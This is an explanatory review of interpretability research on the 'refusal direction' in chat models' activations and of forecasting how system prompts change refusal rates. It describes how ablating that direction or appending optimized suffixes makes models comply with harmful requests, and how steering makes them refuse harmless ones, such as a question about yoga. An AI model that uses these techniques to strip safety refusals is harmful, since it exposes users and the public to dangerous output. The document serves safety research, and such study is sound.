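# Refusal as a direction in activation space, and predicting how system prompts change it

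## What are system prompts, activations and refusal directions?

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer users' requests and to refuse harmful ones. A company that builds a product on such a model usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the conversation and set the assistant's name, tools, tone and rules. The user's message, or request, comes after it, and what the model refuses depends on both. Researchers have also found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Movement along this refusal direction makes a refusal more or less likely, so it may be possible to estimate how a system prompt will change refusals before anyone tests it.

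### One model, many system prompts

Nobody knows exactly how many system prompts are in use, but the number is large. A web crawl for *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) found 349,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Personal accounts can no longer create new ones, but business and educational workspaces can, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) describes workers using them for repeatable, multi-step tasks. Many AI companies keep their system prompts confidential, and outsiders can read only a small part of the total. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from nine sources.

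Most of the text in a system prompt has little to do with safety. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the paragraphs of 407 leaked, reconstructed or published system prompts by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. Their classifier was crude (it got 35 of 48 paragraphs right in a spot check), so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very wide. The prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and new versions could replace thousands of them. Someone reading such a prompt to judge its effect on refusals would have little evidence to use, and would have to repeat the work for each new version.

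Yet a system prompt can have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results in two settings: with no system prompt, and on Anthropic's consumer chat site with a near-final version of that site's prompt. The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response was 94.67% without the prompt and 99.53% with it. Refusals of benign requests also rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately throughout rose from 60% (±14 points) to 94% (±7 points).

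A system prompt can also make a model behave appropriately less often. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that in simulated conversations testing election integrity, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately 93% of the time with no added instructions and 87% of the time on the chat site. Other businesses that build on its models write their own prompts, and Anthropic's figures don't directly measure how Claude behaves with those.

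*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 72 versions of a system prompt on the same requests across 13 models. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under prompts that put answering first. It is harder to predict how much a safety instruction will reduce helpfulness. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one safety instruction improved the handling of harmful requests in all three models tested, but its effect on legitimate requests differed from model to model.

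### From text to activations

A chat model receives the system prompt and the request as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the system prompt first. To build this sequence, software joins the two texts using a chat template and then splits the result into tokens. The template is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the texts and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

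Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. This list is the token's activation. It starts out depending only on which token it is, and a stack of layers then updates it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, each layer makes two additions to the activation x:

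- x̃ = x + Attention(the activations of this token and all earlier ones)
- x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on the token's own numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The models that Arditi and colleagues studied had between 18 and 80 layers. Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. At the end, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, the model runs a forward pass for each token.

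A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation of a word in the system prompt cannot reflect the request that follows, and the activation of a word early in the request cannot reflect how the request ends. The last token before the response is a natural place to measure because the entire input can influence its activation. This token is also the same template marker whatever the user typed, so differences between its activations come from the context.

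The model's first word also follows directly from this token, and refusals tend to open with stock phrases. For each model family, Arditi and colleagues therefore listed one or two tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and added up the probabilities that the model assigned to them. They used the sum to estimate how likely a refusal was without generating a response.

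The last token of the prompt is a good default, but not always the best choice. The most effective refusal direction came from that token in 9 of the 13 models, and from a slightly earlier template token in the other four. Choosing a token is harder for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as Fable 5.1 always does, because many tokens lie between the end of the prompt and the start of the visible reply.

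### Directions and projections

This example uses activations with three entries instead of several thousand, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model's average last-token activation is (3, 2, 4) over a set of harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the difference-in-means, (2, 1, 2), which points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Its length is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. Dividing each entry by 3 gives the unit vector u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which has the same direction and a length of one.

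The dot product of two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The dot product of an activation with u is the activation's projection, which measures how far it lies along the direction. The projection is 2.33 for the harmless average and 5.33 for the harmful average.

With no system prompt, a request might have the activation (2, 2, 0). Its projection is 4/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 2, near the average for harmless requests. Under system prompt A, the same request has the activation (3, 5, 2) and a projection of 5, so prompt A has moved it 3 units along u, to roughly where harmful requests lie. Under system prompt B, the activation is (3, −2, 1). Prompt B moves the activation farther than prompt A does (4.24 units in a straight line, against 3.74), but the projection is still 2.

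The usual reason to expect a direction to have meaning is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes concepts as directions, so that an activation further along a direction goes with more of the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a "furriness" direction, on which an input about cats would have a large projection. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states more precisely that the projection should be monotonically related to the presence of the property, which means that as one grows, the other either never falls or never rises. This condition is weaker than proportionality, so even if the hypothesis holds for refusal, doubling the projection need not double the chance of a refusal.

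A model has to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard explanation, superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are not at right angles to each other. If this explanation is right, a projection onto the refusal direction will also pick up traces of other concepts.

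All this remains a hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists it among the field's open questions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same. Refusal is one of the better-supported cases because Arditi and colleagues intervened on the direction as well as measuring it. When they removed the activations' component along the direction (ablation), models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added a multiple of the direction (steering), models refused harmless ones. However, they warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might actually represent something like harm or danger.

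### What counts as a refusal

A refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that a model refuses. One such rate is not enough to describe safety, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests. Evaluators therefore use one set of requests that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. Answering a request from the first set is called harmful compliance, and refusing one from the second is called over-refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes the benchmark XSTest as pairing 250 safe prompts that look unsafe with 200 unsafe prompts that use similar wording.

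Gupta and Tanwisuth convert the two refusal rates into two other quantities, which come from signal detection theory. Let H be the refusal rate on unsafe requests, F the refusal rate on safe ones, and z the function that turns a rate into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Then:

- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means that the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe. If a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If a new system prompt raises those rates to 95% and 20%, d′ becomes 2.49 and c becomes −0.40. The model would look safer if tested only on unsafe requests, but it is no better at telling them apart from safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts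 mainly change c.

All of these numbers depend on a person or program judging whether each response is a refusal. The easiest method is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", appeared anywhere in it. They also show how this method fails. One model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round, so its response was harmless even though it contained no stock phrase. Another model began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, which phrase matching still counts as a refusal.

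The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and labels it. Judges catch many of these cases, but they disagree about harmful compliance, where agreement matters most. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges from different developers. The over-refusal rates they measured correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.990), but the harmful-compliance rates correlated much less (r = 0.356). One judge put the harmful-compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Judges can also refuse to label a response. In early trials for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked.

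Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges them into two classes for analysis, so each partial response has to go into one class or the other. When Gupta and Tanwisuth checked their judge's six-way labels against one human rater, the two agreed on 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disputes concerned answers that gave safe, limited help. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict about such answers. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described how to inject more safely. Phrase matching could easily have labelled that a refusal, but Anthropic's evaluation counted it as a failure. Labels for harmful compliance are not very reliable, which limits how accurate a forecast of refusal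 rates can be.

### The prediction problem

The usual way to test a new system prompt is behavioral sampling, which means generating responses to a few hundred requests under that prompt and having a judge label each response. This takes time and computation for every new prompt, and the result is subject to both sampling error and mistakes by the judge.

The refusal direction makes another measurement possible. For each request q in a fixed set, run the model up to the last token before the response, once with no system prompt and once under the new system prompt s. Then subtract the first projection from the second and average over the requests:

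shift(s) = average over q of [x(s, q) · u − x(none, q) · u]

Each run is a single forward pass, with no response to generate or label. Measuring the shift separately for unsafe and safe requests gives two numbers, one related to harmful compliance and the other to over-refusal. In the worked example, prompt A produced a shift of 3, but the geometry alone doesn't determine whether that means 5 or 50 more refusals per hundred requests. Converting shifts into refusal rates requires data from system prompts whose refusal rates are already known. A curve fitted to that data would then predict an untested prompt's refusal rate from its shift.

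The method works only if system prompts change refusals largely by moving activations along u, and if equal shifts have similar effects under prompts with very different wording. It would miss the effect of a prompt like B, which alters the model in some other way. It also requires access to activations, which anyone can get for a model with public weights. For a closed model such as Fable 5.1, only the developer could make the forecast, on behalf of all the businesses that write prompts for it.

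## What shows that a single direction controls refusal?

Forecasting refusals from projections makes sense only if movement along the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses. The main evidence that it does comes from Arditi and colleagues. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 blog post that preceded their paper, they describe first searching for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that produce refusals. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce one intermediate signal, and that the model refuses whenever this signal is strong. If so, removing the signal should prevent refusals on any topic, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

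### Choosing one direction from many

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks such as writing a speech. They kept another 32 of each kind for validation.

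For every layer l and every template token i that follows the request, they computed the difference-in-means between the harmful average μ and the harmless average ν:

r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens has 160 candidate directions. To choose between them, the researchers used the total probability p of the tokens that usually open a refusal, converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A value of zero means an even chance of refusing. Each candidate went through three checks on the validation instructions:

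- With the candidate ablated, how low do the average log-odds of refusal fall on harmful instructions?
- With the candidate added, do the average log-odds on harmless instructions rise above zero?
- With the candidate ablated, do the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions stay nearly the same? (The limit was a KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, of 0.1.)

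They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block words like "I". They then chose the remaining candidate with the lowest score on the first check. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same rule and thresholds.

For Llama 3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12 of 32. Ablating it lowered the log-odds of refusal on harmful instructions to −9.7, or about 1 chance in 17,000, and adding it raised the log-odds on harmless ones to 7.7. Llama 3 70B only just passed the second check, with log-odds of 0.13 after the direction was added. The validation sets were also fairly easy, because the researchers had dropped harmful instructions that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse.

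### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues picked the best of 160 candidate directions by their effect on refusal. They ran the main experiments on new instructions, because testing on the ones used for selection would have proved little.

In the ablation experiment, each activation x loses its component along the unit vector u:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

In the earlier worked example, the activation (3, 5, 2) had a projection of 5. Ablation removes only the component along the direction, which leaves (−1/3, 10/3, −4/3), with a projection of zero. The experiment does this at every layer and token, so no later layer can restore the component. The test set was JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, ranging from malware to disinformation. Llama 3 8B normally refused 95% of them, but only 1% with the direction ablated. The share of its responses that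 a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%, so most of its responses were harmful and didn't just leave out the apology. Refusals fell in the other models too.

Adding r has the opposite effect. The addition, x′ = x + r, is applied only at the layer from which r came. In the worked example, adding (2, 1, 2) to the activation (2, 2, 0) gives (4, 3, 2) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. On 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, models that normally answered began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". This half of the result was less surprising because, according to the blog post, Zou and colleagues had already raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in another model by adding a harmfulness direction.

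Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" means that a model stops refusing harmful requests when it cannot represent the direction. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Both conclusions are limited to the models and requests tested, and the strength of the effects varies between models.

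An ablated model might also stop refusing because ablation has damaged it, but the damage seems to be small. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the main exceptions. However, all 13 models lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracies and misconceptions. Llama 3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so ablation had not simply blocked the words. That refusal can depend on a single direction is also a weakness in the safety training of open-weight models.

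### Why a correlation would not be enough

The blog post plots activations from Gemma 7B, and the harmful and harmless instructions form two separate groups along a single axis. This is only suggestive evidence, because the two sets of instructions differ in many ways besides harm, and a difference-in-means reflects all of those differences.

A direction computed to represent harm can mostly track something else. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a "harm direction" at the last token of the instruction in models from 75 separate training runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation in projections, likely because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Differences between models along this direction had almost no relation to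 differences in what they refused.

A direction can track harm without controlling refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. The base models don't refuse harmful requests, but the refusal direction from the finished chat model already separated harmful from harmless instructions in them. Safety training may therefore reuse an existing representation. In a finished model, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*) found that the direction their harm detector used was good at recognizing harmful prompts, but amplifying it did not control refusals.

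The interventions are much stronger evidence than the plot, because if the projection were only a by-product of harmful content, ablating it would not change refusals.

### Finding the direction without refusal phrases

The selection rule relies on a model starting its refusals in a predictable way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that "I can do that!" begins with the same token as "I cannot", while "Here's why I cannot help" begins with a different one. Their method starts from the same kind of difference-in-means candidates but chooses between them without using the model's output.

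COSMIC first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests produce the least similar activations. It then adds each candidate direction to the activations of harmless requests and measures how similar they become to those of harmful requests. It also ablates the candidate from the activations of harmful requests and measures how similar they become to those of harmless ones. Both measurements use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. COSMIC selects the candidate with the highest sum of the two similarities.

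The directions this procedure picked usually controlled refusal, even though the procedure doesn't examine refusals. With the chosen direction ablated, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 90% of 512 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 62%. Adding the direction made Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless request, but Llama-3.1-70B refused only about 70%. Siu and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model also responded more weakly to addition.

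Ablating the refusal direction everywhere had no effect on Gemma-2-27B, which still complied with none of the harmful requests. Compliance rose to 53% when the researchers instead set the projection at one layer to its average for harmless requests. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter, because ablation sets the projection to zero, which may be an unnatural value.

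In one COSMIC experiment, Siu and colleagues used a system prompt that made models refuse everything, which makes it impossible to select a direction by looking for refusal phrases. When the prompt was present only while they chose between candidate directions, COSMIC worked about as well as it did without the prompt on most models. When the prompt was also present while they computed the candidates, results often got much worse. In Qwen2.5-72B, harmful compliance under ablation was 17%, compared with 89% when the candidates were computed without the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, however, improved. For a forecast, it is safer to extract the direction without a restrictive system prompt.

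In the same paper, adding the direction once to models that had lost most of their refusals reduced harmful compliance by 10 to 20 points. Adding two or three times as much gave erratic results, and made Gemma-2-9B comply with more harmful requests than it did without steering. These were unusual models under strong steering, but when converting projections into refusal rates, we can't assume that a larger projection always means more refusal.

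### What produces the signal

The interventions don't show how a request comes to have a high projection. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examines this in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers calculated which small changes at layer 5 would most increase the projection at layer 15. They then matched those changes to features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of directions, many with a recognizable meaning.

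The researchers used three harmless prompts that the model answered. For a prompt about hugging someone, the most influential feature concerned sexual content. The top features included infectious disease for a prompt about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and scams for one about getting a client to pay. Adding any of these features made the model refuse, and the refusal usually matched the feature. For example, with the scam feature added, the model declined to explain how to scam people. Features chosen at random had less effect on the projection. The researchers wrote the prompts to be close to the border between answering and refusing, and they picked layer 5 arbitrarily, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that different kinds of perceived harm contribute to one shared signal.

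*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies how suppressing harm-related features affects downstream refusal features in Gemma and Llama. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that, in Gemma-2-9B, the features most aligned with one part of the refusal direction concerned step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, but apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. Ablating that part at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but more than half of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changed the subject without saying no.

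### Do newer models behave the same way?

The single-direction result mostly holds in newer models, with some exceptions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports ablations on four newer models, largely to study how Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. In Qwen3-8B, a weak ablation left most refusals in place, a stronger one eliminated them, and a very strong one made the text incoherent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer open models with their predecessors and found that, after adjusting for how often the unmodified models refused, only OLMo 3.1 was clearly more resistant to this kind of intervention.

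The result also extends beyond transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan studied models such as Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention. They took a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, mapped it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space and removed it there. Falcon-Mamba then answered harmful requests about as often as when they removed its own refusal direction, while removing a random direction had far less effect. However, they had to estimate the direction from the output of a layer's components before that output was added to the residual stream. Amplifying directions estimated in the residual stream produced garbled text, even in Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' success in the residual stream, but Bosco and Srinivasan were running a different test. They were trying to restore refusals on jailbreak prompts, which wrap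 a harmful request in text meant to get it past the model's safety training.

The most careful replication is probably by Chang and colleagues, who repeated the extraction in twelve models with one billion parameters each. The models came from three training runs on the same data. The researchers safety-trained the model from each run four separate times, changing only the order of the examples. Ablating the extracted direction raised the share of plainly harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%. In the three models where the researchers also tried ablating a random direction, the share changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

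The method for finding the direction was less robust than this suggests. No combination of layer and token passed Arditi and colleagues' checks in all twelve models. In five of them, no candidate passed until Chang and colleagues dropped the limit on side effects. Directions from different training runs were nearly at right angles, and using one unchanged in a model from another run had almost no effect. After a rotation to align the two models' activations, a transferred direction was on average 90% as effective as the model's own. Forecasting refusals therefore requires extracting the direction anew for each separately trained model, even if the training data are identical.

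The original result looks weakest in reasoning models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction whose ablation removed refusals on a varied set of new requests in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written-out reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The choice of token could be part of the difficulty, since that study considers directions from both the end of the request and the end of the reasoning. There is also evidence that refusal involves several directions in ordinary chat models.

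### Control and natural variation

Ablation and addition are large, artificial changes. Ablation removes the component along the direction everywhere, and addition moves an activation by the whole average distance between harmful and harmless requests. A system prompt might move it by a fraction of that and change other things at the same time. Every refusal could therefore depend on the direction even if something else caused the difference in refusal between two system prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ablation and addition to test whether directions are relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation".

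Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string of apparent nonsense that an algorithm had optimized to prevent refusals. The last token's alignment with the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. So text in the prompt can lower the refusal signal and refusals together, at least for one string in one small model.

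Chang and colleagues went further and measured how much of a naturally occurring difference runs through the projection. They first added different amounts of the direction in one model while it answered jailbreak prompts. The unit was the standard deviation of the model's own projections, so the changes were of a realistic size. The rate of non-refusal fell steadily, from 74% at two standard deviations below normal to 48% with no change and 21% at two above. (Their judge overlooked many refusals, so the true rates are probably lower, but the trend is clear.)

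They then took pairs of models from different training runs, which tend to refuse different jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they set the first model's projection to match the second's, relative to each model's average and spread, and checked whether the first model's refusals became more like the second's. If the projection accounted for all the differences between training runs, the refusal patterns would become as similar as those of two models from the same run. The intervention closed 49% of that gap. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the patterns became less similar, so the effect depended on matching each value to its prompt.

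One number per prompt therefore accounted for about half (49%) of the difference between these models. The result depended heavily on the layer and token where they intervened. The 49% came from the last token at layer 13, which Arditi and colleagues' selection rule excludes as too late in the network. At layer 11 and the second-to-last token, the combination that passed the selection checks in the most models, the figure was 3%. The best place to demonstrate control over refusal may therefore be a poor place to measure the differences needed for a forecast.

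## Is refusal really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can control refusal, but their method keeps only the best candidate, so it could not have found a second. Other researchers have since found many more. This matters for forecasting because a system prompt could change refusals by moving activations along a direction that the projection doesn't measure.

### Cones of refusal directions

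In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it to meet three goals. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting directions were competitive with the difference-in-means direction when ablated and better at inducing refusals when added. They also lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average, a drop that was the main side effect Arditi and colleagues had seen.

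Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where b₁ to bₙ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. With two of these basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane: b₁, b₂ and everything between them. Negative multiples are out because moving backward along b₂ should reduce refusals, which could cancel the effect of moving forward along b₁. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, including the mixtures.

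To test this, the researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and counted harmful responses to JailbreakBench requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this began at fewer dimensions in small Qwen models than in large ones. The figure of five therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still qualify, so it is not a count of separate causes of refusal.

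A cone is also compatible with a single underlying direction. Suppose only one direction, u, affects refusal, and it runs through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Each basis vector then has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u, so adding any of them moves the activation some way along u. All five would appear to control refusal, but only through their shared component along u. Finding a second mechanism requires finding a direction that affects refusal independently of u.

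### Why right angles are not enough

The obvious candidate is a direction r at right angles to the difference-in-means direction v. Within one layer, ablating v has no effect on the projection onto r:

r · (x − (x · v)v) = r · x − (x · v)(r · v) = r · x,

because r · v is zero. But the next layer's attention and MLP read the whole activation, including its component along v, and they can use that component to decide how much to write along r. Ablating v early in the network can therefore weaken r later on. Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect when they ran 128 harmful instructions through the model. Ablating either direction lowered the activations' similarity to the other in later layers. Two directions at right angles may thus be two stages of one process.

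The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. The researchers added a penalty for violations to the search and found several directions that came close to passing. Each was weaker than the last, but all controlled refusal far better than random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together produced more harmful responses, and ablating four or more was more effective than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, because the effects of ablating directions that duplicated each other should not add up.

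However, the search was biased toward similarity because its target responses came from models that the researchers had already steered or ablated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

For a forecast, it matters more whether prompt text can move activations along the extra directions at all. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that it can for one of the independent directions. They used an algorithm to write suffixes that would suppress that direction and get the model to comply. The suffixes lowered the activations' similarity to the direction, and the model gave harmful responses 36% of the time, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. But optimized suffixes are very unusual text, so we can't infer from this result how far a page of customer-service instructions would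 move the same activations.

### Different reasons for refusing

Chat models also decline requests that have nothing to do with danger, such as those that refer to a missing attachment, require an ability the model lacks, or ask about the model's childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal from four benchmarks, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that look unsafe. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

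In Gemma-2-9B, directions from different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions computed from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95, so small samples don't explain the differences. The directions may have even less in common than their similarities suggest, because most were computed by subtracting averages over the same pool of harmless requests, which by itself makes them more alike.

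If the direction for incomplete requests has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the safety direction, a system prompt that moves activations 4 units along the first raises the projection onto the second by only 4 × 0.5 = 2. A curve fitted to safety prompts would then predict too small a change in refusals, even if 4 units along either direction had the same effect.

The steering results suggest that the directions have similar effects. The researchers used 200 requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering of Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Rates near 100% leave little room for differences, so this agreement is limited evidence of similarity. At lower strengths, the directions still followed the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, although some of the non-safety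 directions needed stronger steering to reach the same rates. The direction for incomplete requests was the exception in other models. In Qwen-7B, steering along it left both rates at about 50%, where they had started.

The choice of direction did change how the models worded their refusals. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma explained all its refusals by citing what an AI can't do. When steered along the hate-speech direction, it mostly cited harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common explanation even under the "human" direction. Features found with a sparse autoencoder suggest a plausible explanation for why the directions otherwise had similar effects. A small set of features recurred across all the categories, alongside many that were specific to one topic or style of refusal.

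Ablation separates the categories more clearly. When the safety direction was ablated, refusals of hateful or criminal requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A smaller study, *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, similarly found that ablating a direction computed from safety-related prompts did not stop refusals of policy-related ones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports that, on a test set that pooled the categories, ablating the safety direction eliminated only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. These figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse in safety refusals, which should have made them much higher.

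On the same test set, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. This is still one direction, so it would give one number per request. Several directions may therefore seem necessary partly because the first one was computed from too narrow a set of requests.

### Not knowing and not being willing

The categories above differ in topic and phrasing as well as in the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic and phrasing with 213 sets of four matched requests. For example, two requests in a set might begin "How can I find the phone number for" and then name different people. The model should decline the first because the person doesn't exist and it has no answer, and the second because the person is real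 and the number is private. The other two requests keep the wording as close as possible but change the target so that the model can properly answer.

Subtracting each answerable request from its partner gave one direction for knowledge-based refusals and one for safety-based refusals. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. A unit vector in either direction therefore has a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between them and 0.32–0.39 perpendicular to it. The two directions overlap considerably more than most of the 11 categories did, which suggests that differences in topic and wording had exaggerated the separation.

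The overlap was also lopsided. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe partners was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge requests without retraining. A classifier trained on the knowledge requests was only 58–63% accurate on the safety requests, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. So a safety direction would be the better choice for a forecast that has to cover both kinds of refusal with one number.

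The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues projected both onto the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share, and the projections stayed near zero through most of the network before diverging at the end. When they translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary, the common part favored words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that the model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. If so, a projection from the middle layers should predict whether the model refuses better than one from the last layers, which would partly reflect the explanation it gives.

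The matched requests are cleaner than real user requests, because Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. Steering strongly increased refusals in a version of Llama that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal, but much less in the corresponding version of Gemma. A difference in geometry also doesn't establish a difference in cause, as *Refusal is complicated as hell* warns about its own pair of refusal directions.

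### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, so harm and refusal are separate properties. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models also represent them separately. They noticed that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. This suggested that processing relevant to refusal happens between the last token of the request and the last token before the response, although the activations at both can reflect the entire request.

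Zhao and colleagues defined two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests the model refused and one from harmless requests it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with both clusters. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful cluster. At the last template token, they were closer to the answered harmless cluster. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier token seems to carry mainly a judgment of whether the request is harmful, and the later one mainly the decision about how to respond.

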